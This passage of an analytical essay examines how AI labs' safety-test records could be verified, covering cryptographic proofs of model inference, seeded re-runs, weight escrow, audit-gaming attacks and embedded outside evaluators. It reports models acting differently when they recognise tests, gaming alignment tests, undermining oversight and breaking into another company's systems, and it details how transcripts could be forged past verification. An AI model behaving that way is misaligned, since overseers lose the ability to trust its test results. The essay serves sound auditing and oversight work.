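Two years later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with colleagues from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, 1.6 million times as many as South's model. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of these for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds on average. This still takes roughly 72 times the resources needed to run the model normally, and 94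 times at the heaviest load tested. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

Maverick is probably the largest language model whose inference anyone has proved at a usable speed, though *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already converted a DeepSeek model into a form that allows such proofs.

FlashProve's developers proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that their protocol can't certify a false statement. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match. A cautious outsider can use a slow checking program written in Lean, which accepts only the statements that the theorem covers. Someone still has to read the theorem and confirm that it means what people assume.

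*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and lists several things FlashProve leaves unchecked. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one, and an optional setting checks every token in a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. This is a nuisance for a customer, but in item 1,207 the lab could end the transcript just before the model opens the patient files, and every remaining token would be genuine. Sable's proof covers the whole reply and why the reply ended.

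Sable is also cheap enough to consider for a real evaluation. On one GPU, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds, and estimates that such a request costs 6.4 cents. At those rates, proving all 2,000 records would cost about $128 and take just over two days. The proofs would fill about 280 gigabytes. If the lab proved only the 150 records picked by the lottery, it would pay less than $10 and finish in about four hours. Outsiders would then have a 96% chance of catching at least one forgery if 40 transcripts were forged, the same chance an auditor has of catching at least one altered verdict if 40 were altered.

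However, Sable doesn't completely hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which a lab would reach by proving the whole test ten times. FlashProve does hide them, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The transcripts may also be too long for either system. Solberg went up to 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's developers measured windows of 1,024. The transcript of an hour-long attempt to break into a network could easily be longer.

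The biggest drawback of both systems is that their proofs cover a slightly different model from the original. Language models normally use rounded fractions, and the rounding can vary from run to run. A proof requires exact arithmetic, so the developers convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If every position were independent, only 23% of replies would still be identical after ten tokens. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the original at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions.

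The converted models seem about as capable as the originals. Two others that Solberg converted scored within two percentage points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but Solberg didn't measure refusals. A lab usually couldn't prove which model produced a transcript that it had already generated in the ordinary way, so it would have to run the safety test on the whole-number version. Readers would then have to accept that this version fails about as often as the one customers use.

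Other researchers reduce the work by proving only part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run on the 70-billion-weight model Llama-2-70B, limited to eight tokens. The program split the calculation into 163 chunks, committed to the boundaries between them, and proved five chunks in 21 minutes. Swapping the whole model would affect every chunk, so a small sample would expose it, but a sample of five would probably miss a single false chunk. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks much less of the computation, following one path through the model's internal values. It commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older method took 388 seconds to prove a 7-billion-weight model in full. However, this evidence is weaker, and each proof reveals the weights along its path.

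Even a full proof covers only what the model did with the text it received. In item 1,207, that text includes the practice network's replies to the model's commands. If the lab rigs the network to reject every password, the model will fail to break in, and the proof will still be valid. A hidden system prompt has the same effect. Protected hardware has this weakness too, unless the fake hospital runs inside the protected environment with the model. An auditor who opens the record should read the system prompt and the network's replies as well as the model's words.

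South and colleagues suggest letting customers check that the product uses the model that was tested. A customer who gets a worrying answer can ask the provider to prove that the tested weights produced it. Random challenges to a few answers would deter the provider from secretly swapping models, and they wouldn't slow the service because the provider can answer customers at once and prepare the proofs later.

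### Running it again

Giving the same prompts to the same weights again and comparing the results takes much less computation than proving the records with Sable. Re-running the 150 records from the lottery would add 7.5% to the computation for the test, whereas proving them would take three to four times as long as the entire original test.

The second answer often won't match the first, even if the lab was honest. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. Adding the small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. Solberg notes that the order can change with the software and with how many requests the computer handles at once. Once one token differs, all the later ones can differ too.

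The checker can feed the recorded transcript back into the model and look at each token separately, so that one difference doesn't spread to later tokens. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the checker uses these to judge whether the recorded token was plausible. A method called TOPLOC instead compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, allowing for small differences.

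Checking only that a transcript is plausible is a weak standard for a safety test. Suppose the model complies with item 1,207 in 30% of attempts and refuses in the other 70%. If someone replaces a compliant response with a forged refusal, the checker has no reason to reject it, because the model usually refuses.

For a stricter test, the checker needs the random number that the computer used to choose each token. Say the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70 and "Sure" a probability of 0.30, and the rule is to pick "Sorry" if the random number is below 0.70. If the number was 0.82, the answer must start with "Sure", and a transcript that starts with "Sorry" is false. If rounding can shift the probabilities by 0.001, the checker should accept either word when the number is between 0.699 and 0.701, and only the correct word otherwise.

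The lab must not choose the random numbers, because at a 70% refusal rate it would need fewer than two tries on average to find numbers that produce a genuine refusal, and the re-run would confirm that refusal. Sable lets the customer supply part of the starting value for its random numbers. After the lab has registered its plan and the hash of its weights, an evaluation could derive the random numbers from a public lottery draw and the record number. The lab would then also gain nothing by retrying items that the model failed, except in the few cases where rounding changes the answer.

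Song points out that TOPLOC and similar methods require the checker to have the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers, which customers of a closed model never get. An auditor working inside the lab could have all of them. If the lab won't allow that, the two sides could use the scheme in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The lab would hand over signed hashes and later put a random subset of the data into a secure facility, which would repeat the calculations and disclose only what both sides had agreed on beforehand. The two sides would check the facility's computers against each other instead of trusting any single chip.

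FlashProve-Next, Song's own design, is meant to prove that a model's ordinary rounded calculations were done correctly, without converting the model. It checks random samples of the computation and accepts any result that rounding could explain. In tests on five models, honest computations passed all 1.85 million checks of the main matrix calculations. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass.

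Song chose those settings to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, which affects nearly all of the output, and says the system doesn't protect against small changes. A lab that wants to turn a fail into a pass may only need to change "I've opened the patient files" to "I couldn't open the patient files". Lowering the limit on false tokens from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes 6.6 times as much computation. By the same formula, a 1% limit would take over 21,000 samples and still allow nine false tokens in a 1,000-token transcript.

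### Hashes now, weights later

The LessWrong proposal for an unalterable record of each system card's test runs, posted in August 2026, combines several of these methods. The author is probably Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. In the post, the author recalls setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, which fits the career described in Tang's forum profile.

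Under the proposal, the lab would publish a hash for every model version it deploys, as part of the model's name. It would run the system card's tests in a trusted execution environment, which would record the complete transcripts. It would also place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, where somebody would hold it for release on a schedule fixed in advance. The lab might release it once publicly available models were more dangerous on every risk the lab tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and re-run the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model had produced particular outputs.

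A lab makes five claims when it says that nobody altered its results. The proposal would cover two of them well from the start, that a record is included and that it hasn't changed. The protected recording also gives good evidence that the transcripts were true when the lab committed to them, as long as the chip is sound and the lab hasn't rigged the practice network. Outsiders could recount the verdicts once they had the transcripts. Until then, they would need the protected program to count them, or one of the hidden tallies described earlier.

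The proposal helps least with missing records. A complete transcript of one run would not reveal 19 earlier runs on an ordinary computer, so the lab would still need a public register and an independent count. But the hash would show whether the tested version is the one customers use, which none of the five claims covers. It wouldn't show whether the lab had built that version to pass a test it already knew.

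The delayed release could deter fraud, because a lab that faked its transcripts would know that outsiders might eventually run the real model. The deterrent is weak if the lab itself judges when the model can be released. An outside body should decide when other models have caught up, and there should probably be a latest release date. The escrow holder would also have to check the copy against the published hash on the day it arrives. Otherwise the lab could deposit a useless file and nobody would find out for years.

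Putting the weights in escrow creates a second copy that could be stolen, and some transcripts would be unsafe to publish even after the weights were released. Repeating a test exactly would also require the original software and random numbers, as well as either the same kind of hardware or a way of calculating that gives identical results on any machine. The lab should put the software and random numbers in escrow with the weights.

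## Genuine records, misleading results and the role of outside evaluators

Proof that the named model wrote every transcript doesn't show how the model behaves outside the test. A lab that knows the test items in advance can train a model to do well on them and badly on everything else, and every record of the test will still be genuine.

### How a bad model passes an audit

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model while keeping it private. Their main example is an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. An auditor will certify the company's model if it decides more than 95% of a set of test claims correctly.

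The company sees the test claims before it has to commit to a model, so it builds its training data around them. It includes each test claim with the right decision, then adds near-copies, each with one detail slightly changed, and labels the copies "deny". It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions, in the ordinary way. The tree decides the test claims correctly and denies almost everything else. The company can truthfully prove that it trained the model properly and that this model passed, because it manipulated only the training data.

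In experiments on six public datasets, the attack produced models that scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The models scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss because the researchers had deliberately put wrong answers in the rest of the training data. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair even though it treated men and women very differently. Standard statistical tests for differences between the training data and the audit data didn't expose the fraud, because adding extra copies of the audit items made the two look alike.

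Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as designed, and the other three would be if the auditor used public test data. One scheme, which certifies that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, fails even if the developer never sees an audit set. The developer can weaken that protection by entering the same person's record several times.

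Most of the experiments used decision trees, with only preliminary results for neural networks, so they don't show how large the gap could be for a language model. But the lab in the running example wrote its own 2,000 items, so it could simply train the model to refuse those requests. It could also do this by accident if the items were in the training data.

The remedy is to change the order of events. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test items, and the developer proves the result on those. If the auditor draws n items and allows a margin of d, the chance of wrongly passing or failing a model is at most

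2 × e^(−2nd²)

With 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points, this is below 0.1%. The auditor passes a model whose measured error is up to two points over the limit, and its true error could be two points higher than that. The true error of a model that passes is therefore almost certainly no more than four points over the limit.

The formula's four-point margin covers the worst case and would be useless for a safety test with a pass mark of 1%. But measured failure rates vary much less when failures are rare. If a model fails 20 of 2,000 fresh items, the ordinary confidence interval puts its failure rate below about 1.5%.

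Finding fresh test items is harder. Unless protected hardware hides the items, the lab sees them when it runs the test, so each one is fresh only once. Luck and colleagues think that audits are unlikely to be secure if they use public test data, or reuse data that the developer has largely seen. An outside evaluator could write new items after the lab publishes a hash of its weights. A lab that writes its own items can't show that they are independent of the model.

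### Wrong grades and recognised tests

Fresh test items don't help if the grading is wrong. Nobody had altered the records behind the HealthBench scores that OpenAI later corrected in its GPT-6 Astra system card, or those behind METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, so receipts for both would presumably have passed verification.

A test can also give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the main limits of testing a model just before release. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen.

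Suppose the model in the running example recognises 1,600 of the 2,000 items as tests and refuses them all. It takes the other 400 for real requests and complies with 15% of them, which gives 60 failures. The lab honestly reports a failure rate of 3%. Customers who make the same requests would see a rate of about 15%, because the model would take nearly all of their requests for real. Fresh test items wouldn't correct the reported rate if they looked as artificial as the old ones.

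The receipt scheme could help a little here. A grader who reads the model's reasoning could note whether it mentions being tested, and the lab could commit to that note along with the verdict. Outsiders could then check a subtotal for each group and would see that all 60 failures came from the items the model took for real. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and the notes would miss those cases.

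### Is it too early to verify anything?

Some researchers think it is too early to verify safety claims. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", and that the field mostly needs far more evidence.

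She wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they mainly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, help set safety standards. And it would expose evaluators who did poor work or were too friendly to the company.

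Cotra's argument is convincing for a statement such as "the risk of sabotage is low". It is much weaker for "the model failed 60 of 2,000 items", which is precise enough to check today. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors are meant to make more claims precise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A *safety case* combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Somebody still has to judge whether a 3% failure rate is low enough to support that argument, and Cotra is right that no accepted standard exists.

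Labs don't need a standard to start making commitments to their records, and they can't make them retrospectively. If researchers in 2028 find a reliable sign that a model recognized a test, they will want to look for it in the transcripts from 2026. Commitments made in 2026 would show that nobody had edited the transcripts since. The lab would also have to keep the files, but 2,000 transcripts of ordinary length take up only a few dozen megabytes.

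Commitments would also support the kind of investigation that Cotra prefers. She writes that outside scientists have to trust that evaluators such as METR "are not outright lying", but shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement. She also says that METR left its prompts and code out of its report on how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A published commitment to the prompts would let METR show them to a sceptical scientist later and prove that they hadn't changed since the commitment was published.

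A lab might publish a hash even when it could have published the text. To prevent this, labs should seal only what they have a specific reason to withhold, and state the reason.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

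Their main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Even if Anthropic had committed to every score on the day it was measured, the range would be just as wide, because the uncertainty is about how to interpret the scores.

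METR could also compare what Anthropic had published with private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unpublished version of the company's August risk report and a great deal of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold, a conclusion it could not have reached from receipts.

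However, readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

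Anthropic said that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of what makes one lab faster would probably help its rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted material, but accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all. Outsiders still cannot tell whether every redaction serves the stated purpose.

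Someone who reads both the full and public versions of a report can judge whether the redactions are justified. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance.

A committee of the British parliament has asked to see the full 2026 assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping the material out of public view, but argued that Anthropic could show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

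### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work inside the company: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they run.

| Assessor | What it will study | Notable terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
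| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, and one public report on released models |

These assessors can investigate things that a record of a final test doesn't contain. Apollo will look at whether training rewards models for undermining oversight, and whether models have tried to do so during OpenAI's internal use. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce will read raw reasoning and many transcripts from past runs, so it might notice that a model had recognised that it was being tested.

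The agreements leave OpenAI with considerable control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends, provides their devices, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models.

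If Transluce's most worrying finding concerned that model, the public wouldn't hear about it. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but there is a useful limit: it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in an interview, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

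Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news may well keep quiet.

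OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and assessors may agree. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of serious security flaws, including jailbreaks that work widely, because publishing a flaw before the developer can fix it would help attackers.

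### Sealing what the redactions hide

A company and an evaluator that can't publish the full text of a report could still fix it with a commitment. METR and Anthropic could have done this in four steps:

1. METR finishes its draft and has a hash of it timestamped before Anthropic reads it.
2. Anthropic corrects errors and marks the passages it wants to redact.
3. They make a separate salted commitment to each redacted passage and each file of evidence behind it, and print the commitment where the passage would have been.
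4. Both sign the whole list and enter it in a public log.

The salts are essential because many redactions hide a single number, such as a speed-up between 1.0 and 5.0. Without salts, a rival could guess that number in a few dozen tries.

If Anthropic later gave Byrne's committee a confidential copy, the committee could recompute each commitment and confirm that the passages matched those behind the public report. If a redacted sentence contained the figure 2.4 and the copy had 1.6 instead, the recomputed commitment would not match the original. A court could run the same check in five years. Anthropic could also disclose only some of the passages.

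This adds only a little for the text alone. METR presumably has its own copy and would notice a changed sentence, though its agreement with Anthropic might stop it from telling anyone. The commitments would matter more for the evidence. If METR studied the internal benchmark scores and computing data on Anthropic's premises, Anthropic may hold the only copies, and without the commitments nobody could prove in 2030 what METR saw in 2026.

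The timestamped draft would show how far the company influenced the conclusions. During the 2025 review, METR and Anthropic exchanged comments and further evidence, and METR revised its text several times while Anthropic revised its own report. Many such changes are corrections that improve the result, but a regulator who could open the first and last versions would see whether METR had softened a finding after the company read it. METR could also have committed to the private reports behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the day each was ready. It wrote one for each participating company before the companies approved what it could disclose.

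The parties could also agree on a date for opening the passages. Information that would help a rival in November 2026 may be nearly worthless two years later. In one of the contracts OpenAI has published, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years. If the parties set a date, someone other than the lab should hold the full text and the salts, because a lab that lost its salts could never open the passages.

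A commitment wouldn't oblige Anthropic to show the committee any part of the transcripts. It also wouldn't show whether Anthropic had given METR all the relevant data, or whether METR had interpreted the data correctly. If an evaluator had seen a misleading selection of files, the commitment would only preserve that selection.

### Why a lab would bother

Receipts add little direct work. Hashing and timestamping a report takes seconds, and splitting it into passages might take a day. Even the 50 hours of reading in the audit of 150 records is small compared with METR's work at Anthropic, which took roughly 1,100 hours if two and a half people worked 40 hours a week for 11 weeks.

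Lawyers may see a larger drawback. Once a lab has sealed its records, a court that obtains them can tell whether anyone has changed them, and the lab can't quietly correct an embarrassing mistake. An honest lab gains credibility in return, but only if its readers know how a sealed result differs from an ordinary one, and at present few would.

Labs are therefore unlikely to adopt commitments widely unless evaluators or governments ask for them. One opportunity is the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges that AI companies made in September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House expects six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies could write commitments into their first audit contracts without waiting for the standards. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI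 already presents its embedded assessments as a way of keeping its promises under the Accord.

Auditors whom the companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. A commitment stops an auditor from changing a finding unnoticed, but not from examining the wrong things. To reduce this conflict of interest, METR refuses payment for its assessments, although it accepts access and free use of models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot either. But Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. A reader could reasonably want to know about these donations, even though they were unrestricted personal gifts and Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

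Transluce publishes these figures under a policy designed to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The standard requires a conflict-of-interest policy (requirement 2.3) and a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities (requirement 5.4). Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The Forum could add a requirement that evaluators commit to their full findings before a company redacts them. A single evaluator that insisted on this might lose the work to a less demanding one, but a company would find it harder to refuse if every evaluator using the standard did the same.

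### Mistaking the seal for a safety certificate

Wider adoption could lead people to read more into a seal than it proves. Luck and colleagues warn that the certificates they studied can create a false sense of security even when the cryptography works perfectly. Most readers of a system card would not know that "cryptographically verified" might mean only that nobody had changed a file.

The mere existence of a check can reassure people, as it did voters in Takoma Park. Most of those who answered the 2009 survey said that online checking increased their confidence, although nobody had yet been able to look up a code.

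Labs should therefore state beside the result what a seal covers, in words that readers can understand without knowing cryptography. For the 2,000 records, the notice might read: "The lab has not changed these records since 3 March. This does not show that the test was good or that the model is safe." An auditor could let the lab use the word "verified" only if it prints the second sentence as prominently as the first.
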